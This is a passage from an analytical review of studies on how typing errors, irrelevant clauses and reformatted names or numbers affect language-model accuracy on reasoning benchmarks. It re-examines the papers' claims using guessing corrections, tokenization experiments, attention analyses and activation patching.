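| Mistral 7B | Mistyped keys | 11.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 12.1 |
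| Qwen 3.5 9B | Mistyped keys | 7.5 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 13.9 |

Zhu and colleagues concluded that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable. The table's results for swapped letters largely support this. Accuracy fell most on GSM8K in three of the four models, and Gemma's losses on GSM8K and HellaSwag were about the same. With mistyped keys, however, accuracy fell most on GSM8K only in Llama, by a margin of less than a point. Gemma lost more than twice as much on PIQA and HellaSwag as on GSM8K.

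GPT-4o shows the same pattern on 100 questions from each test. Mistyped keys lowered its accuracy by 14 points on PIQA and 4 on GSM8K, while swapped characters lowered it by 18 points on GSM8K and not at all on PIQA. Swaps may do more harm on GSM8K because they can change the problem itself, for example by turning 48 into 84. This is a simpler explanation than disrupted multi-step reasoning, which would not obviously explain why one kind of typing error does so much more harm than the other.

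The size of the drop also varies widely between experiments in the same paper. Swapped letters lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy by 27.8 points in the main comparison, but by only 1.2 points, from 69.4% to 68.2%, in another experiment with the same model and error rate on 500 GSM8K questions. Mistyped keys lowered the model's accuracy by 18.0 points in the main comparison, 5.2 in the second experiment and 38 in a third, which had 100 questions. Chance can't explain gaps this wide. Zhu and colleagues used different samples and prompts in some of their experiments, which may be part of the reason. Given this variation, a difference of a few points between two tests means very little.

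The way a program generates the errors matters too. When MulTypo added errors at the 10% rate, the average English score of the Gemma models that Zhao and colleagues tested rose from 56.4 to 57.5. The Qwen average fell by 3.5 points and the OLMo average by 1.7. The Gemma models were newer and the tests mostly different, but these losses are far smaller than the 12 to 17 points that Gemma 2 lost on average in the four-test comparison.

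### Correcting for lucky guesses

PIQA questions have two options, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. Gemma's fall from 84.3% to 64.5% therefore lost it more than half of its margin above chance. On GSM8K, guessing scores close to zero, so a fall of the same number of points leaves much more of that margin.

The usual correction supposes that a model can really answer some share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which rearranges to

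*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

For Gemma on PIQA, *c* is 0.5, so *k* is (0.843 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.686 on clean text and (0.645 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.290 with swapped letters. Gemma lost 58% of its score above chance. On GSM8K, *c* is zero, and *k* fell from 0.804 to 0.586, a loss of 27%.

The next table does the same for all four models. Each cell gives the share of the above-chance score that the model lost, first with swapped letters and then with mistyped keys. Zhu and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated from the published figures.

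| Model | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13%, 18% | 58%, 50% | 51%, 42% | 27%, 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%, 33% | 50%, 67% | 57%, 49% | 40%, 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 26%, 33% | 79%, 75% | 47%, 40% | 49%, 30% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17%, 20% | 44%, 43% | 25%, 28% | 33%, 16% |

PIQA now loses a larger share than GSM8K in every model, with either kind of error. GSM8K loses the smallest share of the four tests in every model when keys are mistyped, but arithmetic still does clearly worse than BoolQ when letters are swapped.

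The floor set by guessing also helps explain why accuracy seemed to fall most on arithmetic as typing errors increased. Zhu and colleagues point out that GSM8K had the steepest decline, from an average of 61.9% with mistyped keys in 5% of the words to 19.1% with 30%. Over the same range, PIQA fell from 70.8% to 48.9%, which is no better than guessing between two answers, so it had little room to fall further.

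Mistral scored 45.4% on PIQA at the highest error rate, below the 50% that the correction assumes a model would get by guessing evenly. It may have left some questions unanswered or favoured the wrong option. With swapped letters, corrected accuracy still falls by a larger share on PIQA than on GSM8K in all four models, as long as the assumed score from guessing on PIQA is above 44%.

MMLU questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. In the results of Gan and colleagues, eight typing errors reduced the average MMLU score's margin above 25% by 55%, and the average GSM8K score by 54%. The apparent gap between arithmetic and exam questions therefore almost disappears on average, although individual models differ. Mistral-7B lost a larger share on GSM8K (56% against 40%), and Llama2-7B lost a larger share on MMLU (75% against 61%).

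The multilingual results change even more. Zhao and colleagues give scores for one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The table compares scores at the lowest and highest typing-error rates, because these results include no clean scores. Belebele is a reading test with passages, and MMMLU is a translated MMLU. The last column is again calculated from the published scores.

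| Test | Options | 10% errors | 70% errors | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 3 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 13 | 56% |
| Belebele | 4 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 15 | 29% |
| MMMLU | 4 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 12 | 66% |
| MGSM | None | 53.8 | 38.8 | 15 | 28% |

Scores fell by the most points on MGSM, by a small margin, but the proportional loss was more than twice as large on MMMLU, the test that depends most on stored knowledge. With the simpler program that ignored the keyboard, the model lost a larger share on MGSM (74% of its score) than on MMMLU (48% of its above-chance score). If that program also altered numbers, it would have changed some of the problems themselves, as swapping digits does.

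### Many quantities, many chances to misread

Misread quantities add up over a word problem just as slips in its steps do. If typing errors make a model misread any one quantity 2% of the time, it will read all the quantities in a problem with six of them correctly only

0.98<sup>6</sup> = 0.886,

or 89% of the time. That is a drop of 11 points, compared with 2 on a question that depends on a single quantity, although the model makes no mistake in its reasoning.

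A large drop in accuracy can therefore come from a low rate of misreading. With swapped letters, Gemma kept 73% of its accuracy on GSM8K. If each problem depended on six quantities, misreading about 5% of them would produce that result. This assumes that misreadings are independent and that each one ruins the answer. In practice, a model can sometimes work out a damaged word from context.

At a fixed error rate, longer problems also contain more errors. At 10%, a 50-word problem has five altered words and a 20-word question has two. But length alone doesn't determine how much accuracy falls, since BoolQ questions come with a passage and BoolQ lost the fewest points to swapped letters. A passage often contains several clues to the same answer, whereas a price in a word problem usually appears once.

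Mistakes in the reasoning steps could also add up to the same loss. To distinguish them from misreading, researchers could give a model the story about Maya's apples with typing errors in it and ask separately how many baskets she sells a day, what a basket costs, how long she sells them for and what the stall costs. If the model answered all four correctly but still failed the full problem more often than it did with clean text, misreading those quantities could not be the whole explanation.

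Another approach is to test harder mathematics, because if typing errors disrupt reasoning step by step, accuracy should fall more on problems with longer solutions. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B algebra questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Swapped letters lowered its accuracy from 68% to 60%, a loss of 12% of its original score. On GSM8K, the same model fell 13 points from 92%, a loss of 14% of its original score. The loss was therefore no greater on the harder problems, but each test had only 100 questions, so a real difference could easily go undetected.

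Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen models on problems from AIME, a much harder competition, in five languages. Accuracy generally fell as typing errors increased, most of all in Bengali and Russian. They suggest that harder problems may be even more vulnerable to these errors, but the evidence is weak because they used only 60 problems per language, so each problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

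### Lost knowledge and misread questions

A typing error doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learnt in training, so it can't erase a fact. At most, it can keep the model from recognising a word or retrieving what it learnt about that word. If the fact is missing from the weights, the model will also fail the correctly typed question and a question that asks only for that fact.

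Maya's problem requires the fact that a week has seven days. Three simple checks would separate the likely causes of a wrong answer:

| Cause | Clean problem | With typing errors | "How many days are in a week?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| It has the fact but fails to retrieve it in the problem | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| It stumbles over the typing errors | Right | Wrong | Right |

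Comparing average scores on different tests is a poor substitute for these checks, partly because few tests measure knowledge alone. BoolQ supplies a passage, so it mostly tests reading. PIQA and HellaSwag draw on everyday knowledge, but the model also has to understand and compare the options. MMLU comes closest to measuring only knowledge, although some of its questions require calculation.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the pieces of each altered word with those of the original word, and all four models returned to their clean accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy had to recover because the repaired input was identical to the clean one, as they acknowledge. They still infer from the recovery that the typing errors damaged only the input and left the models' reasoning intact. The result does rule out lasting damage, which a typing error couldn't have caused anyway, but a model might still reason worse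 while it is working from a garbled question.

Unlike typing errors, damage to the model itself affects its answers to clean questions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) damaged OLMo-2 7B by editing its weights. They estimated how much a small shift of the weights in each direction would worsen the model's predictions, averaged over many texts. This average effect is large for directions that matter for many texts and small for those that matter only for a few. They then removed many of the directions with small effects from three of the model's layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could recite word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%.

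The edit affected other abilities unequally:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model went wrong only in the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both before and after the edit, the model worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the total as 260, and the edited model gave 220. Because the question and every step before the final sum were the same, neither misreading nor a wrong method can explain the error. Merullo and colleagues chose this example and note that not all outputs match so closely. Redoing the arithmetic in all the wrong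 solutions would show how often the edited model still used the right method.

Guessing also affects these percentages. On the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, so the model kept about two thirds of its score. But those questions have up to ten options, and if guessing alone would score 10%, the model kept only 43% of its above-chance score. Its accuracy on the computer science questions hardly changed.

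Merullo and colleagues edited the model's weights, while Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in the questions. In both cases, accuracy fell slightly on questions with a supplied text and much more on arithmetic. Because such different changes had similar effects, the cause can't be identified from which tasks lose the most accuracy.

A model can also fail to use a fact it can recall. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tests models on questions that combine two facts. To answer who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice, for example, a model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. The researchers first removed the questions for which a model couldn't recall each fact separately, so missing knowledge can't explain the remaining errors. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters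 got between 31% and 53% of the questions wrong when they answered without writing any steps.

The researchers then located the neurons (single units of the network) that contributed most to each fact when they asked the model for that fact alone. Amplifying the activity of these neurons on the questions the model had failed corrected 31% of the errors for Mistral-7B, 35% for Llama 2 7B and 38% for Llama 3 8B. Amplifying the same number of random neurons corrected 3%, 18% and 1%, respectively.

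They attribute more than a third of the failures to poor retrieval, but that is probably an overestimate. The neurons for the second fact push the model towards "Mary Barra", which is also the answer to the whole question, so amplifying them could produce the right answer without improving retrieval. Amplifying only the neurons for the first fact is a fairer test, because they push the model towards "General Motors", which isn't the answer. This corrected 18% to 21% of the errors, well above the random result for Mistral and Llama 3 but barely above it for Llama 2.

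These questions involve no arithmetic, and they require more facts than school word problems, which rely mostly on very common ones. Merullo and colleagues found that their edit barely affected accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on company chief executives by 78%. If retrieval is also more reliable for common facts, it should seldom fail on a word problem without typing errors. A typing error might still prevent retrieval, and asking a model how many days there are in a "wekk" would test this directly.

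## What changes inside the model when the question is altered

With an open model, researchers can inspect and interfere with the calculation behind an accuracy score. Several groups did this in 2026 with altered word problems. Zhu and colleagues traced the harm from typing errors to broken-up words, which they say draw the model's attention away from the facts of the problem. Han and colleagues looked for the layer at which a new name or number format causes an error. In both studies, the measurements do not fully support the explanation.

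### Tokens, attention and activation patching

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model reads it, and the same text always produces the same tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that most tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often. As a result, a common word becomes one token, while a rare string of letters stays in pieces. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), "young" is one token, but the misspelling "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", which is called token fragmentation.

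For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it in a series of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. Part of each update is attention, in which a token takes in information from itself and the tokens before it:

information taken in by token *i* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> *v*<sub>*j*</sub>.

Here *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the information available from token *j*, and *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight of that information for token *i*. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in components called heads. When a model is about to write 4 × 6 for Maya's apples, we would expect some heads to put a large weight on "4" and "$6".

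Activation patching means copying states from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its states. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some of its states with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those states carried information about which building the prompt named.

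Patching results can mislead. A successful patch shows only where the model processes the difference between the two texts, so copying a state from a text about the Louvre into a run on a text about the Colosseum can't find the parts of the model that handle landmarks in general. A state copied from a late layer also includes the results of the earlier layers. And if the model needs two components at once, restoring either alone may do nothing, which makes both look unimportant.

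### Broken words and the attention they draw

Zhu and colleagues measured the share of a model's attention that went to the tokens of misspelt words. When 10% of the words had swapped letters, that share was 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, 12% for Mistral 7B, 19% for Gemma 2 9B and 31% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Harmless filler such as "um" and "you know" drew less than 2.5%. In Llama, the share for misspelt words was highest in the middle layers and again near the end. The researchers call this attention to misspelt words "attention diversion".

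Those shares look less dramatic when compared with the attention the same words get when spelt correctly. In a check for a later experiment, the broken tokens drew 12.1% of the attention and the corresponding words in the clean question drew 7.9%, so the errors moved about 4% of the attention. The paper's illustrated example is far more extreme. Typing errors lengthened that question from 48 tokens to 63, the broken tokens took 67% of the attention in four of the middle layers, and Llama answered 4 instead of 14.

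Extra attention to a misspelt word could also be useful, since the model has to work out what the word was. Zhu and colleagues tested this by weakening attention to unusual tokens, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to 31 points. They concluded that the model needs the broken pieces to reconstruct the text. But their method counts a token as unusual if its state is far from the average, so it may also include correctly typed numbers.

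Tsuji and colleagues give more direct evidence of repair. They asked models to name a word from its definition (a cygnet, for "a young swan") and inserted stray characters into the definition. Then they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to the errors. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Accuracy on correctly spelt definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons also help the model process correctly spelt words. The researchers also found attention heads that respond to typing errors by spreading their attention widely over the context instead of concentrating it on a few tokens.

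### Broken tokens or longer questions?

Typing errors break up the words in a question and also increase its token count. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 500 GSM8K questions in five versions.

| Version | Average length in tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4 |
| Filler such as "um" | 63 | 68.6 |
| Neutral words added to match the length | 62 | 66.2 |
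| Mistyped keys | 62 | 64.2 |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2 |

They concluded that fragmented words, rather than added length, cause the accuracy loss, because mistyped keys lowered accuracy more than neutral padding did. But the difference was 2 points, or ten questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. Swapped letters also fragmented the words as much as mistyped keys did, yet lowered accuracy less than the padding.

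The bigger problem with the control experiment is that swapped letters lowered Llama's accuracy by only 1.2 points, against 27.8 in the main comparison. Whatever caused the larger loss was almost absent from the control, so the control can't show what that cause was.

Zhu and colleagues accept that the swapped letters don't fit, but rely on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had solved the clean question. Fragmentation was the best single predictor of failure. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of failure by 1.93, or by 2.84 when the change in length was held fixed. However, the regression did not hold the error rate fixed, and the share of words with errors ranged from 5% to 30%. Questions with more errors have more broken tokens, but they also have more damaged numbers and less readable text, so fragmentation may partly reflect the number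 of errors.

A cleaner test splits words into smaller tokens without changing their spelling. Most tokenizers' vocabularies include single letters and short fragments, so a program can give the model "baskets" as "b", "ask" and "ets", or one letter at a time. Zheng and colleagues did this to every word of the question. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

| Model | Normal tokens | Random splits | Single characters |
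|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.3 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

Splitting text into smaller tokens therefore lowers performance by itself, and by much more in some models than in others. Newer models are affected too. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, the most robust model in its multilingual tests, lost 11% of its performance on average when the text was split at random and 16% when it was split into single characters.

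But these losses are too small to account for the effect of typing errors. Llama lost 16 points when every word was split into single characters, and 27.8 points in the main comparison of Zhu and colleagues, where only one word in ten had swapped letters. The two experiments used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, fragmentation seems unlikely to be the main cause, since breaking up ten times as many words reduced accuracy less.

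Splitting numbers into tokens differently can even improve arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do when they write 1,000,000, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' own results count against fragmentation as the main cause. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions with the kind of character confusions a scanner makes. These broke up three times as much of the text as swapped letters did, but the model still solved 93% of the GSM8K questions, compared with 95% when the questions were clean and 79% when they had swapped letters. They conclude that fragmentation is necessary for the damage but not sufficient, because the pieces must also be unfamiliar. But they also attribute most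 of the GSM8K failures to altered numbers, which they say are usually too short to break up, and this would mean that fragmentation isn't necessary either.

### Restoring attention, content or both

A typing error changes which tokens the model reads, and it also changes where the attention goes. Zhu and colleagues tried to find out which of the two matters by restoring them separately. They took 100 GSM8K questions with swapped letters in 10% of the words. To restore the attention, they copied the attention scores from a run on the clean question into every layer. To restore the content, they replaced the starting states of the broken tokens with those of the original words. They then calculated

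recovery = (accuracy after restoring − accuracy with errors) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with errors).

A recovery of 100% means the model returned to its clean accuracy, and a negative value means the intervention lowered accuracy further. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −41% [−88, −8] | +56% [24, 88] | +71% [41, 103] |
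| Mistral 7B | 24 | −25% [−87, 10] | +25% [−8, 56] | +54% [17, 94] |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −59% [−164, −3] | −27% [−100, 15] | +45% [9, 79] |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 14 | −164% [−625, −64] | +21% [−100, 83] | −50% [−300, 18] |

Zhu and colleagues think this suggests that attention and content depend on each other. They argue that correct attention to the wrong token is harmful because it makes the model read the wrong value more reliably. Only restoring both attention and content recovers a good part of the lost accuracy.

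Llama got 34 fewer of the 100 questions right after they were altered. Restoring the attention lowered its score by another 14 questions, restoring the content raised it by 19, and restoring both raised it by 24. Restoring both therefore recovered five more questions than restoring the content alone, and the intervals overlap almost entirely, so it would be just as reasonable to conclude that the content accounts for most of the damage to Llama. Restoring both left Qwen with seven fewer right answers than restoring neither, but the interval is wide enough that the true effect could be a small gain.

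The researchers support their claim with an interaction term, the recovery from restoring both together minus the recoveries from restoring each alone. It is positive in all four models. For Llama it is 71 − 56 + 41 = 56 points, 41 of which come from the harm done by restoring attention alone.

That harm may instead come from forcing one text's attention onto another, whatever the texts are. The researchers checked that their procedure leaves the output unchanged when the question contains no errors, but in that case the copied attention is the model's own, so the check can't rule this out. A better control would force the clean question's attention onto a harmless variation, such as the version with "um" in it, and see whether accuracy falls.

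The two interventions may also have overlapped, because the published procedure describes no step for holding the attention at its faulty values while restoring the content. If the model recalculated its attention from the restored words, as it normally would, restoring the content also repaired much of the attention.

### When the typing error hits a number

The study's strongest result is that models failed more often when swapped letters affected a number. Zhu and colleagues took 237 cases in which one of the four models had solved the clean question, then examined its answers when 10% of the words had swapped letters. The answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Once they accounted for whether a number was hit, neither the proportion of broken tokens nor the share of attention those tokens drew helped to predict a failure.

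Zhu and colleagues correctly explain that a quantity usually appears only once in a problem and that nothing else in the text can replace it. But swapping two digits also changes the question itself. Suppose Maya's stall costs $12 instead of $20, and a swap turns this into $21. A model that answers 168 − 21 = 147 has read the question and reasoned correctly. The answer in the key is still 156, so the program records a failure of reasoning.

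The share of the total loss that comes from altered numbers depends on how many numbers the question contains. If a question has three numbers of two or more digits, a 10% error rate has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>) of altering at least one of them. If such a change raises the failure rate from 33% to 77%, altered numbers add about 12 failures for every 100 questions that the model had solved. That would be a large part of the loss but not all of it. The 33% failure rate when no number was altered is far higher than the rate at which answers change when the same question is asked again, so misspelt words must also matter.

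The researchers could have settled this by leaving digits unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues did with their typing-error program, or by working out a new answer for each altered number and marking a model right if it gave that answer.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues controlled where the errors appeared. They used GSM-IC, the set of word problems with an added irrelevant sentence, and swapped letters either in the text needed for the solution or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant part. Across four models and 400 questions, errors in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0). Errors in the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 6.2), which could be due to chance.

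This is good evidence against attention diversion as the main cause. The broken tokens drew extra attention in both versions. If the harm came from attention leaving the important facts, misspelling the irrelevant sentence should also have done harm, but it did very little. The errors mattered when they damaged something the model needed to read. As in the regression, some of the damage to the relevant text probably changed the question itself, since that text contains the numbers that determine the answer.

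### Attempts to repair the text

If misspelt words were the whole problem, correcting them should help. Zhu and colleagues tried several remedies on 100 questions with Llama 3.1 8B. One was a "noise-aware" prompt, which told the model to expect errors. Another had the model rewrite the question before answering it. In a separate run with its own baseline, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did the rewriting. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered on GSM8K.

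| Method | Mistyped keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +13% | −29% |
| Noise-aware prompt | −25% | −50% |
| The model rewrites the question | +50% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B rewrites the question | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the typing errors had reduced the number of correct answers by 16 and 14. The best result is a gain of only eight questions, and most of the others are within the range of chance. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test, self-correction lowered accuracy from 73% to 13%. The researchers attribute the drop to the model rewriting the passage. Guessing would score about 50%, so many of the replies probably contained no usable answer.

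A program that turned every "baksets" in a question back into "baskets" would restore the original tokens exactly, and the attention with them, because the same text always produces the same tokens. Zhu and colleagues argue that correcting the spelling doesn't restore the original tokens, and that these methods fail because each one addresses either the content or the attention but not both. Neither claim can be right for a correction that succeeds. If a rewritten question doesn't help, the rewriting must have missed some errors or introduced new ones.

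Their last method flags suspicious words without seeing the clean text and replaces each with a similar dictionary word. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, but 22% to 25% of its repairs were false. Across four models and two tests, it produced no significant improvement. The researchers also point out that no such program can repair a number. An altered number is still a valid number, and nothing in the text marks it as an error, so a person who had only the altered question couldn't repair it either.

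The only repair that always worked was to supply the exact tokens of the original words, which amounts to giving the model the original question.

### Restoring the question layer by layer

Researchers can learn more from patching by restoring the clean question's states at progressively later layers. Restoring them at an early layer has nearly the same effect as giving the model the clean question. After some layer, restoring them no longer helps, because the rest of the computation has already used information from the altered question. The layer at which recovery stops gives a clue to what kind of information went wrong.

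*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) studies the effect of irrelevant clauses, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Qu and Gomes made their own version of GSM-NoOp because Mirzadeh and colleagues never released theirs. For each template, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses, and a person chose one that was plausible but made no difference to the solution. Qu and Gomes also wrote a neutral clause for every question, with the same length and numbers but nothing to calculate. Llama solved 95.0% of the questions without a clause, 89.8% with the neutral clause and 78.0% with the distracting one. A neutral clause without digits lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

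They then took 346 questions that Llama solved with the neutral clause but failed with the distracting one. One layer at a time, they replaced the model's states for the whole question with those from the neutral version, let the model write its solution, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Recovery stayed at 1.00 (full recovery) up to layer 22, then fell to 0.10 by layer 36.

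To interpret this drop, Qu and Gomes ran the same procedure on pairs of questions that the model solved correctly. When the two questions differed by one arithmetic operation, the effect also faded between layers 22 and 36. When they differed only in their numbers, it lasted longer, falling from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40. The distractor's effect therefore resembles that of changing an operation rather than the numbers. They conclude that the distractor disrupts how the model plans what to calculate, but not how it reads the question or does the arithmetic.

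This fits the written errors in earlier experiments, where models subtracted the small kiwis but made no arithmetic mistakes. But patching only shows where in the model the difference between two texts has its effect. If a model treated an ambiguous clause as changing the calculation, reasonably or not, its plan would change in the same layers, so the method can't distinguish a blunder from a defensible reading. A person chose each clause, but the researchers checked only a random sample of the finished questions.

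Qu and Gomes also looked for the attention heads responsible. They found 134 heads in layers 23 to 36 whose attention to the irrelevant clause made the model less likely to start a sentence that used it. When they doubled the output of these heads, the model got 51% of its failed questions right, compared with 19% when they doubled a similar number of random heads elsewhere in the model. The control makes the 51% less impressive, because many of the wrong answers were evidently so unstable that almost any disturbance could correct them. Doubling the heads that made the model more likely to use the clause also corrected 33%, which is hard to explain if the two groups of heads simply oppose each other.

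Switching heads off gave a clearer result. With both groups of heads off, the model solved only 2% of the ordinary questions it had solved before, compared with 98% when the researchers switched off the same number of random heads. Two people who didn't know which heads were off then classified 60 of the new failures from each condition. They agreed that 91% of the failures with the selected heads off came from wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% with the random heads off.

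In one of these problems, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles wide, so it needs 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads switched off, the model used the right method but answered 5,570. With the selected heads switched off, it worked out the time per mile but then gave 398 minutes as the total. This suggests that the selected heads matter for choosing operations. But they were switched off on ordinary questions, so the failures don't show that a distractor interferes with the same heads.

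Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, patched smaller parts of the question. They translated GSM8K into Hindi and Malayalam, which have fairly free word order, and rearranged the phrases. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by about 15 points in each language. For 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam questions that the model got wrong only after the rearrangement, they restored one kind of word at a time. Restoring the phrases that tie a quantity to a thing corrected the most answers, which suggests that the model had failed to match numbers to the right things. But the study reports no comparison with random words or random disturbances, and the control in Qu and Gomes shows how many answers a disturbance alone can correct.

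### New names and number formats

Han and colleagues used edits that should not change what the question asks. They replaced the characters' names in 341 GSM8K problems and reformatted the numbers in another 336, such as writing "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted an answer as flipped only if it went from right to wrong.

| Model | Flips with new names | Flips with new number formats | Failures corrected by patching |
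|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates are surprisingly high, given that rewording lowered accuracy by only a few points in the tests by Faghih and colleagues (mostly on other models) and that changing names had only a small effect in GSM-Symbolic.

Mistral's 63.1% flip rate in the number group is hard to reconcile with the accuracy reported for a later version of the model. Only answers that were originally right can count as flips, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the original questions in that group. Han and colleagues don't give its original accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues measured 39.7% on GSM8K for the next version, which is lower than even Mistral's overall flip rate of 45.1%.

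The two groups used different prompts, which can change a score considerably. The 677 pairs may also be easier than the full set. The rates would at least be possible if the researchers had kept only questions that the models could already solve, but they mention discarding only ambiguous pairs, and the total of 677 is the same for all three models. The program may also have counted something other than right answers turning wrong. For example, "5 dollars" in the question might lead a model to end with "18 dollars" when the program accepts only "18". The paper does not report the original accuracy or the number of answers that changed from wrong to right, both of which would help explain the rates.

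Han and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there, to find the first layer at which the original and edited questions led to different words. For Mistral, this was layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and 11.6 when it didn't. The averages were 13.0 and 14.7 for Llama, and 17.2 and 19.5 for Qwen.

This earlier divergence may be unrelated to the failure. Most of Mistral's flips (about 212 of 305) came from new number formats, while most of the pairs that didn't flip (about 248 of 372) had new names. If a new number format changes the states sooner than a new name does, the flipped pairs will diverge earlier on average for that reason alone, so the two kinds of edit need separate comparisons. The divergence layer is also a poor predictor of flips. Given one flipped pair and one unflipped pair, using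 it to choose the flipped one would be right between 54% and 61% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A second measure, based on how often the difference grows from one layer to the next, did better for Mistral (68%) and about the same for the other two models.

The paper bases its main claim on the patching results. For 60 flipped questions per model, the researchers replaced the states of the changed tokens with those from the original question, trying each layer. This corrected 43 of Llama's failures but only 3 of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. They call Llama's failures "localized", Mistral's "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled".

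But patching in the first layers should have worked for nearly every question in every model. If two questions differ only in the name, Maya in one and Priya in the other, restoring the changed tokens in those layers recreates the original question, which the model had answered correctly. That is why Qu and Gomes found full recovery in the early layers. A score of 0 out of 60 suggests that something went wrong with the patching.

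The most likely cause is misaligned tokens. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" or using a longer name can shift every later token by one or more places. The formula in Han and colleagues uses the same position in both versions, and the paper describes no step for matching tokens that have moved. If they skipped this step, they often replaced a word's state with that of its neighbour. The three models also split text into tokens differently, which could account for some of the gap between them.

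The difference between "distributed" and "entangled" rests on another experiment, in which the researchers switched off either all the attention or all the other processing in one layer at a time. In Mistral, switching off attention corrected 27 of the 60 failures, and switching off the other processing corrected 21. In Qwen, the counts were 24 and 29. Gaps of five or six questions could easily be due to chance. The researchers also made dozens of attempts on each question, one for each layer and component, without a control to show how many answers random interference would have corrected.

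Han and colleagues argue that their repair experiments support their categories. They shifted the models' internal states in the average direction from the edited questions to the originals, which corrected 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. They predicted this order, but the difference between Llama and Qwen is not statistically significant. Retraining a few selected layers gave similar results, and directly editing Qwen's weights made it slightly worse. They don't report how many correct answers these repairs made wrong. Even in Llama, whose fault the researchers call localized, the repair left about 88% of the failures uncorrected.

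The analysis also focuses on the token where the final answer appears, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. If a new number format made Mistral leave out the second step of its solution, the omission would affect everything after it. Comparing the two versions at the answer would show that they had diverged, but not which step had gone wrong.

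## Planting errors in the reasoning steps

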